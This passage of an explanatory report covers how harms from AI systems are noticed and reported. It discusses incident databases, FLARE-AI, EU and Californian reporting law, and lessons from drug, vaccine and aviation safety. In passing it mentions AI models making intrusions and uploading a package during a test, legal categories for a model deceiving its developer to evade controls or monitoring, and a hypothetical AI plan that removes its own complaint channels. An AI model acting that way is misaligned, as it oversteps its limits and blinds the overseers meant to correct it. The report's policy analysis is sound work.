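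Other people protected themselves without trying to change the system. Food couriers in China ignored the routes their app suggested and took shortcuts they knew. A Google Images user who expected results for "wedding" to show only heterosexual couples searched for "lesbian wedding" instead. Workarounds like these can solve a problem immediately, but the developer may learn nothing from them. The system can also limit them. Booking.com users who manipulated their scores to correct its hotel ratings could not get a rating below 2.5, the algorithm's minimum.

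The effects of public pressure do not always last either. Elon Musk disbanded Twitter's AI ethics team after buying the company. Ride-hailing drivers raised their fares by turning off their apps together to simulate a shortage, but DeVrio and colleagues note that the companies kept using algorithms to pay drivers unequally. The paper does not assess how effective each kind of response is, so it does not show how often pressure works.

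### Are visible faults overrepresented?

Dai and colleagues argue that social media mainly exposes faults that can go viral. Grok's public replies fit this view, as do the two versions of GPT-4o, since the extreme version was gone in days and the milder one lasted for months.

Known cases cannot show how many faults users miss, because a case becomes known only after somebody notices it. The GPT-4o update, for example, shows only that public complaints can work quickly. Searches that do not rely on complaints are better evidence. Anthropic found four intrusions by reading its own records, and OpenAI found signs of distress on a scale that complaints could not have revealed. But both searches covered only what the companies had decided to look for, so they too may have missed a good deal.

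A fault can become public without going viral. The Habib case, for example, reached court because a family had lost a child and found a lawyer. Harms that are private, gradual and too small to sue over are more likely to stay hidden, particularly if the developer has no reason to look for them.

The clinic's late appointments would probably be among them. A screenshot of one appointment date would interest nobody, and few delays would justify a lawsuit.

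## What incident databases and reporting laws collect

If a nurse connected the late appointments to the clinic's scheduling system, they could report the problem to a public incident database. In some places the law might also require the supplier to report it. The databases accept reports of almost any kind of harm, but most of what they record comes from the news. The laws can cover events that never make the news, but only a few kinds, and the reporting deadlines start only after somebody has discovered the event.

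### Where the databases get their cases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which has used a leaderboard of contributors to encourage submissions. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, scans reputable news media for reports of harm. Volunteers around the world maintain AIAAIC, which accepts submissions from the public but draws mainly on published sources such as news articles.

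Sidhu and colleagues explain that the three databases define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms. AIAAIC includes events that could have caused harm, but only if they have become public. The OECD counts only actual harm as an incident and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to one. If a nurse spots a dangerously late appointment and moves it earlier, the AI Incident Database could list this as an incident and the OECD could call it a hazard. AIAAIC would leave it out unless it became public.

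### Why the counts are not rates of harm

A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the amount of use. The databases supply neither figure, because they count only the events that somebody noticed and publicized. Suppose a database lists 200 chatbot cases one year and 400 the next. If each case represents the same number of harms in both years and chatbot use has tripled, the rate of harm has fallen by a third. But the number of harms hasn't changed if the increase came from journalists covering twice as large a share of them.

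It is also unclear what counts as one incident. A Dutch algorithm falsely predicted that thousands of low-income residents had committed benefits fraud, which could be one incident or thousands. If 500 clinics use the same faulty scheduling system, the total could be 1, 500 or the number of patients affected. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's unsolved problems, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

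Even the share of incidents of each kind is hard to work out, because the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some based on the cause of a failure and others on the harm it did, and nobody has applied any of them to every entry. The databases are more useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen, which takes only one well-documented case.

They are less useful for finding out why it happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into three groups. The clinic's fault could come from any of them:

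- A system factor is a problem in how the developer built or trained the system, such as standing instructions that favor new patients.
- A contextual factor is a problem in the system's surroundings, such as a calendar tool that doesn't display the doctor's notes.
- A cognitive error is a failure in how the system handles the task, such as reading "within six weeks" as "after six weeks."

A report that a visit came too late fits all three. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the system's activity logs, its documentation and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the organizations using their systems keep this information and give it to investigators on request. Public databases rarely have this information because they depend on volunteers and published sources, and because the logs may contain private data.

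### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source system, to make reporting easier and to fix the problems they had found in the 12 reporting systems they compared. Three of those 12 let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's program for reporting vulnerabilities, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to security flaws.

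FLARE-AI accepts flaws, near misses and incidents involving any general-purpose AI system. A report takes four main steps.

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be illegal.
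2. The form shows only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30.
3. FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. The reporter can download it without giving a name or leaving a copy on the server.
4. FLARE-AI suggests developers, security agencies and databases that might need the report, and the reporter chooses which of them should get it.

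Reporting a flaw once, instead of separately to each organization, could save a great deal of work when the flaw affects many products. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, it was a live demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It sends some reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a standard identification number and publish a notice about it.

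There is little evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research. They tested early versions with security researchers, who reported real flaws they had already found. Filing a report through FLARE-AI does not fulfill a company's legal duty to notify a regulator.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

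- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers do not have to report near misses. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. A provider that does not have all the facts in time can send an incomplete report first.

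The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find. The authorities have seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and must notify the European Commission immediately.

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for listed sensitive uses such as biometrics, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission published draft guidance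 on Article 73 in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

The clinic's scheduling system might never count as high-risk, even though a late appointment can seriously harm a patient's health. A system can qualify by being a safety component of a regulated product, but under the 2026 regulation, a system meant only to improve efficiency or convenience does not perform a safety function.

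Under Article 85, people outside the company have a right to complain to the authorities about violations of the Act. For some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the responsible authority is the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can act on a complaint but doesn't have to. If a national authority asks it to look into such a system, it must say within four months whether it intends to act and, if not, explain why.

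The Act has a separate duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay." The 2026 postponement does not apply to this duty.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in nearly its final form, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

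- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

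The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Only the fourth item covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it probably would not have counted as a loss of control, but it might have counted as deception.

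A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but it is only required to review reports from developers.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

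New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. An earlier version defined safety incidents in terms of disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final law uses California's definition instead. Under that definition, a model's deception can count as an incident before it does any harm, but most other near misses do not count.

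The table compares the two sets of rules in most detail here with the AI Incident Database.

| | Who reports | Do near misses count? | When the clock starts | Who sees the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Yes | There is no deadline | The public |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems (others can complain under Article 85) | No | When the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident | National authorities and the European Commission |
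| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | Only some deception by a model | When the developer discovers the incident | The Office of Emergency Services, which sends lawmakers an anonymous summary |

### The time before discovery

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long a harm can go undiscovered. Suppose a system harms people for 200 days before its developer finds out. If the developer then takes all 15 days to report and the authorities take all seven days to act, 222 days will have passed since the harm began. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 2 would reduce the total to 209 days, or by about 6%. Halving the time to discovery would reduce it to 122 days.

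Months can pass between an incident and its discovery. One of the intrusions by Anthropic's models took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August. A 15-day deadline that runs from discovery would have started only then.

Such deadlines also give a company a reason not to look too closely for problems, since it has nothing to report until it finds one. The EU partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after they go on sale. How well this works will depend on what the plans cover, since a plan that tracked only crashes and complaints would miss the fault at the clinic.

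### What companies and governments do afterward

Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied the responses to 1,060 AIAAIC cases submitted before December 2024. They read 200 cases closely to develop a list of ten types of response, then used a language model to look for those types in the whole set.

| Response | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Public statement by those responsible | 51.0% |
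| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% |
| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Change in law or company policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Permanent end to a product or feature | 4.4% |

The statements include denials as well as apologies. After a crash involving its automated driving system, for example, Tesla released vehicle logs suggesting that the driver was at fault. 25% of cases led to a remedy, which the researchers defined as a penalty, compensation, removal or recall. Of these, only compensation directly gives something to the people harmed. In 20% of cases there was a reform meant to prevent the harm from recurring, such as a new design or law.

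These figures are rough. On a sample of 200 cases, the model's answers about responses agreed with human judgments 87% of the time. Errors matter most for the rare responses. If the model wrongly found compensation in 3% of the cases that had none, those errors would account for about 30 of the 65 compensation cases it identified.

The sample could also overstate or understate how common remedies are. News coverage pressures companies to respond, so remedies are probably less common for harms that never reach the news. But news stories often leave out private settlements and unannounced repairs.

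A smaller study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), examined 40 campaigns against algorithms used in areas such as policing, hiring and welfare to learn what makes organizations abandon them. In 24 of the campaigns, at least one organization had abandoned the algorithm. The researchers chose cases that covered many fields and had plenty of public documentation, so this 60% can't be taken as the success rate for campaigns in general.

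They found that organizations usually responded faster when criticism was highly visible. Oregon had spent four years piloting an algorithm that predicted child mistreatment. Two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, which had also prompted questions from a US senator, officials decided to stop using it. Courts could force an organization to give in, but this took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people receiving home care spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

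A case in Arkansas resembles the clinic's. The state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get, and many lost hours they depended on. One of them wrote to the state asking it to return to assessments by people. Nobody there could explain the cut. The complaint was specific and went to the right organization, but it took three years, a court case and press attention to end the algorithm's use.

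Most organizations that abandoned an algorithm did not review its past decisions. Employers, for example, did not reconsider the applicants it had rejected. Idaho, however, restored the care budgets its algorithm had cut, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family its algorithm had falsely accused of fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

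Critics sometimes acted before an algorithm caused harm. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers learned that the state planned to use an algorithm to allocate home care. They asked nurses to fill out the assessments for 1,200 patients so they could estimate how the algorithm would affect each one. They could do this only because they knew about the plan in advance. In Pittsburgh, the public didn't hear about a predictive policing algorithm until the city had been trying it out for more than a year.

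### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

Companies have the evidence and often don't share it, which is the strongest reason to make reporting compulsory. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive records such as an AI agent's written reasoning, which could show how an attack succeeded. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that developers publish the reports they receive. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies in a recent study regularly reported incidents.

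Critics have objected to the cost and scope of these laws, with some success. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because companies and governments found them more burdensome than expected. California legislators responded to criticism of SB 53 by limiting some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

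Another reason compulsory reporting tends to be narrow is that a law that can penalize companies for not reporting an event has to define that event precisely. A voluntary database can more freely include near misses and controversies, because listing them does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A legal duty may also encourage staff to describe events in ways that keep them just below the reporting threshold. The European Commission has tried to reassure providers of general-purpose models that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation goes further and protects people who report their own mistakes.

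Voluntary channels are still needed when the law requires reporting, because the two catch different problems. A legal duty is most useful when the company knows about a serious harm and has the logs to explain it. If the company doesn't know, the duty does nothing, and reports from the people affected matter most. SB 53 allows for such reports but doesn't require the state to read them.

SB 53 also protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but the legislature removed that provision.

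### Confidential or public reports

There are good reasons to keep some reports confidential. They may contain a working attack, a user's private conversations or a company's trade secrets. Longpre and colleagues warn that attackers would target any central store of unfixed flaws, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep the reports it produces. Companies may also be more candid with a regulator if they know that competitors and potential opponents in court will not read their reports.

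But confidentiality prevents other people from protecting themselves. CalMatters points out that California's yearly summary will not identify the models involved, so a hospital reading it could not tell whether it used one of them, and outside researchers could not check whether the state had responded properly.

Johnson and colleagues give another reason for publication. In the cases they studied, critics were less likely to get a problem fixed, or the algorithm withdrawn, when the organization dealt with them privately. Users had complained that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until one post about it went viral, when it invited the post's author to a private call. The author came to believe that Zoom was serious about fixing the problem, but other users had no way of knowing what it had promised.

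The study relied on public sources, so its sample leaves out cases in which a company quietly fixes a fault after a private complaint. Private complaints could therefore work more often than they did in the sample.

Only parts of a report are dangerous to publish, but much of the dispute is about reports as a whole. The CERT Coordination Center can alert affected companies before it publishes a notice about a flaw. An incident regulator could similarly publish the product's name, the kind of harm and the dates, while keeping the logs and any attack instructions secret. Those facts would be enough for another clinic to check its own appointments.

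## What older reporting systems show about missed reports and delay

Nobody has measured what share of the harm done by AI systems gets reported, or how long a fault usually lasts after the first report. Medicine and aviation have collected reports for decades, and Dai and colleagues drew on the American systems for vaccine reactions and flight safety in designing their proposal. Records from medicine show that doctors report only a small share of drug reactions, and dangerous drugs have often stayed on sale for years after the first report.

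### How many drug reactions go unreported

To measure missed reports, researchers need a second, more complete count. They might search every patient's records at a hospital for several months, list the drug reactions they find, and check how many had been reported to the authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that made such comparisons. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

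Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. Studies of one particular serious reaction to one particular drug had a median of 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting program. Reporting was much better at an Australian center cited in the same review, where staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

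If 94% of harms go unreported, the reporting rate is 6%, and 50 reports represent about 830 harmed people (50/0.06). At the 1% rate assumed earlier, they would represent 5,000. Rates from the middle half of the drug studies give estimates from about 280 to 2,500.

The reporting rate for AI could easily be lower than for drugs. Doctors learn about side effects in training and often see the patient again. The drug studies also count only the reactions that a careful search could identify, so an illness that nobody connected with a drug counted as neither reported nor missed.

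### From the first report to withdrawal

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the time from the first report of a drug's adverse reaction to the year any country first withdrew the drug. The median gap was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. For a quarter of all the drugs, the gap was 15 years or more.

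Doctors have become quicker to report problems with new drugs, but this has not led to quicker withdrawals. Drugs whose side effects were discovered early took about as long to be withdrawn as others, and the delay did not consistently shorten for drugs launched after 1960. This is surprising because the search for withdrawn drugs ended in 2014, which should make the delays for recent drugs look shorter. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could be included only if it was withdrawn within nine years.

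Reported deaths did not always lead to quick withdrawal either. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), the same researchers examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death and 47% after more than two years. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until 1974, when Norway and Sweden did. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

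Some of this delay was reasonable. A single report may be a coincidence, and withdrawing a drug takes it away from patients it helps. Even at the time of withdrawal, the best evidence for 71% of the 462 drugs was case reports, which are weak evidence because they describe individual patients without a comparison group. Both studies leave out drugs that regulators kept on sale with a new warning, so six years is not the typical wait for a response of any kind.

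### The rotavirus vaccine

Reports led to much faster action on RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea and vomiting in young children. US regulators licensed it on August 31, 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 other infants. The difference could have been due to chance, but the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and a federal advisory committee asked for monitoring.

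By July 7, 1999, the federal vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains why these could not settle the question. In an ordinary year about 51 in every 100,000 infants developed the condition, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Chance alone would therefore produce about 15 cases in the week after a dose:

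1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15.

The system had received only 11 reports of cases that began within a week of a dose given before June. CDC knew that many cases go unreported, so the true number could have been well above 15, even though the vaccine looked harmless from the reports alone.

CDC therefore looked at hospital records, which do not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in Northern California, infants were 5.7 times as likely to develop the condition in the week after a dose as unvaccinated infants of similar age. That figure was based on a single case, and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota gave a similar rate. CDC called the evidence inconclusive but still advised doctors, in its bulletin of July 16, to postpone the vaccine until November. Waiting would do little harm, because the rotavirus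 season was four to six months away in most of the country, and it would allow time for more data to arrive.

Two larger investigations then confirmed the link. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the risk in the two weeks after the first dose was 20 to 30 times the normal level, which meant one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. The advice to stop using it had come less than eight months after the first reported infant developed symptoms.

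*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) later matched the reports against the two investigations and estimated that 47% of cases had reached the reporting system, far above the usual rate for drug reactions. Much of this reporting probably came after the warning. The study covered 84 cases that occurred by the end of June 1999. A week later, when CDC was deciding what to do, the system had only 15 reports, which could cover at most 18% of those cases.

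### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck and used mainly for arthritis, increased the risk of heart attacks. Most of this timeline comes from *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004), a senior official's testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

- In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx.
- In June 2000, the FDA received the results of a trial with about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks were about five times as common among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller.
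- In April 2002, the FDA approved a new label that described this result.
- In September 2004, a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken Vioxx for 18 months or longer. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

The 2000 trial had no placebo group, because a placebo would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis without pain relief. Its result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or, as Merck argued, that naproxen prevented them. The placebo trial ruled out Merck's explanation.

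Voluntary reports contributed almost nothing to detecting the heart attack risk of Vioxx. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions. The first report of an acute heart attack linked to Vioxx arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the drug was approved. The reports passed the usual statistical threshold for a warning only in the last quarter of 2004, after Vioxx was withdrawn. People filed about 93% of the 2,422 reports after the withdrawal, about heart attacks that had happened before it. The search used a few specific medical terms, so it may have missed earlier reports filed under more general ones.

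Patients' health records could have revealed the problem much sooner. In European databases covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found a strong association between Vioxx and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. They did not adjust for other causes of heart attacks, and they note that getting access to such records can take up to a year. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British family doctors' records to compare each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use some months earlier. This method would have shown a higher risk within two years of the drug's launch, while comparing patients with similar people would have taken three years. Both teams knew in advance which drug and which illnesses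 to examine, which nobody monitoring new drugs would have known.

#### Why reports missed the heart attacks

Intussusception is rare, and most of the reported infants became ill within days of a dose, so a doctor could easily suspect the vaccine. Heart attacks are common in older people and have many causes, so a doctor whose 70-year-old patient had one after a year on Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends health records over voluntary reports for studying such common conditions.

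The clinic's scheduling fault resembles Vioxx more than the vaccine, because late visits and worsening illness both have many other possible causes.

#### Why the evidence did not lead to action

A lack of reports explains only part of the delay. Vioxx was on sale for about 64 months, and the FDA had the results of the 2000 trial for 51 of them.

Graham (2004), an FDA drug safety scientist, blamed his own agency in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*. He told the Senate that the office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about its dangers, and so had a reason to deny them. The agency's safety office could only try to persuade it. When his study linked the drug to heart attacks, he said, managers pressed him to change his conclusions and one called the work a "scientific rumor." He also objected to the FDA's standard of proof, under which a drug counted as safe until a study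 showed with 95% certainty that it was not. Applying the risks found in Merck's trials, he estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States.

Kweder defended the agency at the same hearing. She said that studies of patient records had disagreed, and that such studies have trouble separating a drug's effect from those of smoking, diabetes and other risks. She said long placebo-controlled trials were the best way to determine the drug's heart risk, and that the FDA had made sure Merck's trials monitored patients' hearts.

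The disagreement is largely about what to do while the evidence is uncertain. CDC advised against the rotavirus vaccine on evidence well short of 95% certainty, but it asked only for a pause of a few months outside the rotavirus season. Vioxx patients, by contrast, were in pain every day. But they had other painkillers, and the FDA could have restricted the high dose tested in the 2000 trial without taking the drug off the market. Graham thought the FDA should have banned that dose.

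### Aviation reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

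The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to another agency, because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses. It asked NASA to collect the reports, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each report form has a strip with the reporter's name, which NASA stamps with the date and returns without keeping a copy. NASA's staff then remove any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them on to the authorities with the names attached.

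A report can also protect the person who files it. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and the FAA finds out from air traffic control. It can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot

- broke the rule by accident
- sent NASA a report within 10 days
- has had no other violation in the past five years
- did not commit a crime, cause an accident or show a lack of competence.

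Pilots can use the returned strip to prove they reported in time, so they have a reason to report a mistake even if they think nobody noticed it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 alerts that month to organizations that could correct a hazard, but it cannot force them to act.

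NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits the reports with contributing to several changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. It also acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. But the volume of reports shows that many professionals will describe their own mistakes if doing so is safe and useful to them.

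People who work with AI systems have similar reasons to keep quiet. A clinic manager who approved a schedule without reading it may not want to tell the supplier or a regulator that the schedule delayed a patient's treatment. A nurse who caught such an error before it affected a patient has less to fear from reporting it, but nothing to gain. An independent body that accepted these reports in confidence could learn about near misses that developers now rarely hear of. Unlike clinic staff, pilots have an added reason to report problems, because they are on board when something goes wrong.

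### Complaints about banks and lenders

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator created after the 2008 financial crisis, forwards each customer's complaint to the company concerned, which normally has 15 days to respond but can take up to 60. The bureau also publishes complaints in a database without the customers' names.

This puts a customer with a wrong charge in touch with the company that can refund it. But a company can refund everyone who complains and keep charging everyone else. To correct the practice itself, the bureau or someone else who reads the database has to find the pattern and act on it. The bureau has sometimes done so publicly, as in 2022, when it used complaints to criticize how the three largest credit-reporting companies handled disputes.

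### What carries over to AI

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend that governments collect reports of harm from AI much as they do for drugs. California's governor requested the report, which appeared a few months before the state passed its incident-reporting law. The report argues that even perfectly designed safety rules cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need to know what happens once people are using a model. Existing regulators could often act on harm reports without new powers over AI, and reports that no regulator could act on would show gaps in the law.

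The history of drug withdrawals supports collecting reports, since even anecdotal ones were often the best evidence available. It gives less reason to expect regulators to act on them quickly. The FDA had authority over Vioxx throughout, and drugs whose side effects became known early were not withdrawn any sooner. A reporting system for AI would probably need a rule about who must respond, and how soon. Graham's testimony also suggests that the people who approved a product should not be the only ones to judge reports about it. Most AI developers are the only ones who judge reports about the models they release.

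The CDC could interpret 15 reports only because it knew roughly how many doses infants had received and how often the condition occurs without the vaccine. Outsiders rarely know how much an AI system is used or how often the reported problem occurs without it.

The vaccine also stayed the same during the roughly 44 weeks in which the reports accumulated. OpenAI's two GPT-4o updates in the spring of 2025 were only four weeks apart. If a developer changed its model that often, 15 reports over 44 weeks would amount to one or two for each version. Pooling them would help detect a fault that all the versions shared, but it could hide one that began with the latest update. One advantage of frequent changes is that a jump in complaints just after an update points to the update as the likely cause, whereas Vioxx did not change in any way that could have revealed its harm.

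A developer can also restore an earlier version of a model for every user in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas 39% of the 462 withdrawn drugs left the market in only one country. But the long delay with Vioxx came before the decision to withdraw it, and better technology does not shorten that kind of delay.

The studies of Vioxx suggest that AI developers should search their own records as well as wait for reports. Health records could reveal the harm from Vioxx because they included both prescriptions and heart attacks. AI developers have plenty of records, but these often omit any harm that followed. The scheduling system's developer, for example, may know when each appointment was but not what happened to the patient afterward. The clinic has both pieces of information, and a group of clinics could combine their records to check whether patients became sicker after the system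 delayed their visits.

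## What reports can do about plans that cannot be undone

An effect is irreversible if stopping or changing the system afterward does not restore what was lost. A clinic that discovers its late appointments are making patients sicker can change the next schedule, but it can't restore the health patients have already lost. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Whether a loss is irreversible in this sense matters less than how much can still be saved when a report arrives.

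### Four situations

Sometimes the harm can be stopped and repaired. If an AI billing system overcharges customers, one complaint can be enough for the company to fix the system and refund everyone, including customers who never noticed. To do this, the company needs records of who was overcharged and must be willing to look through them. Most organizations in Johnson and colleagues' study did not do this kind of review after abandoning an algorithm.

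In other cases the harm stops but leaves a lasting loss, as when a disease progresses because a visit came too late. A report can protect later patients, prompt the clinic to call in others who may need checking, and help the injured patient win compensation. Sunstein argues that some losses differ in kind from money, though they are not infinitely valuable. A patient may be owed money for such a loss even if the money does not replace it. Most of these losses fall on people harmed before anyone recognizes the pattern, and there may be thousands of such people if few of them report the harm.

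Some harms continue after the developer switches the system off. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later finds that the model helps people make weapons, deleting its own copy won't remove the copies other people have downloaded. Leaked data and malicious software can spread in the same way, as happened with the package that one of Anthropic's models uploaded during a test. A report can still stop further downloads and warn the people affected, but it has to reach both the developer and whoever holds the copies. A warning helps more when the leak exposed passwords, which people can change, than when it exposed their medical history, which they can't.

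The hardest case is a plan that removes the people or institutions that would report it. Suppose a hospital group asks an AI system to cut costs, and the system's plan closes the patient complaints office and moves the clinic 40 miles away. The patients who find it hardest to travel stop coming. Complaints fall, and the plan looks like a success to the managers. If patients die, their relatives may complain for them, as families have done in the lawsuits against OpenAI. But if the plan also weakened the courts, the press or the regulator, the relatives would have nobody to complain to. Reports can help only if they come before the plan is complete or go to someone the plan cannot affect.

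There is no sharp line between these situations. A leak can still be repaired while nobody has opened the file, but a week later it may be too late. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A new forest may eventually grow there and look much like the old one, but its ecology will be different.

### The value of waiting

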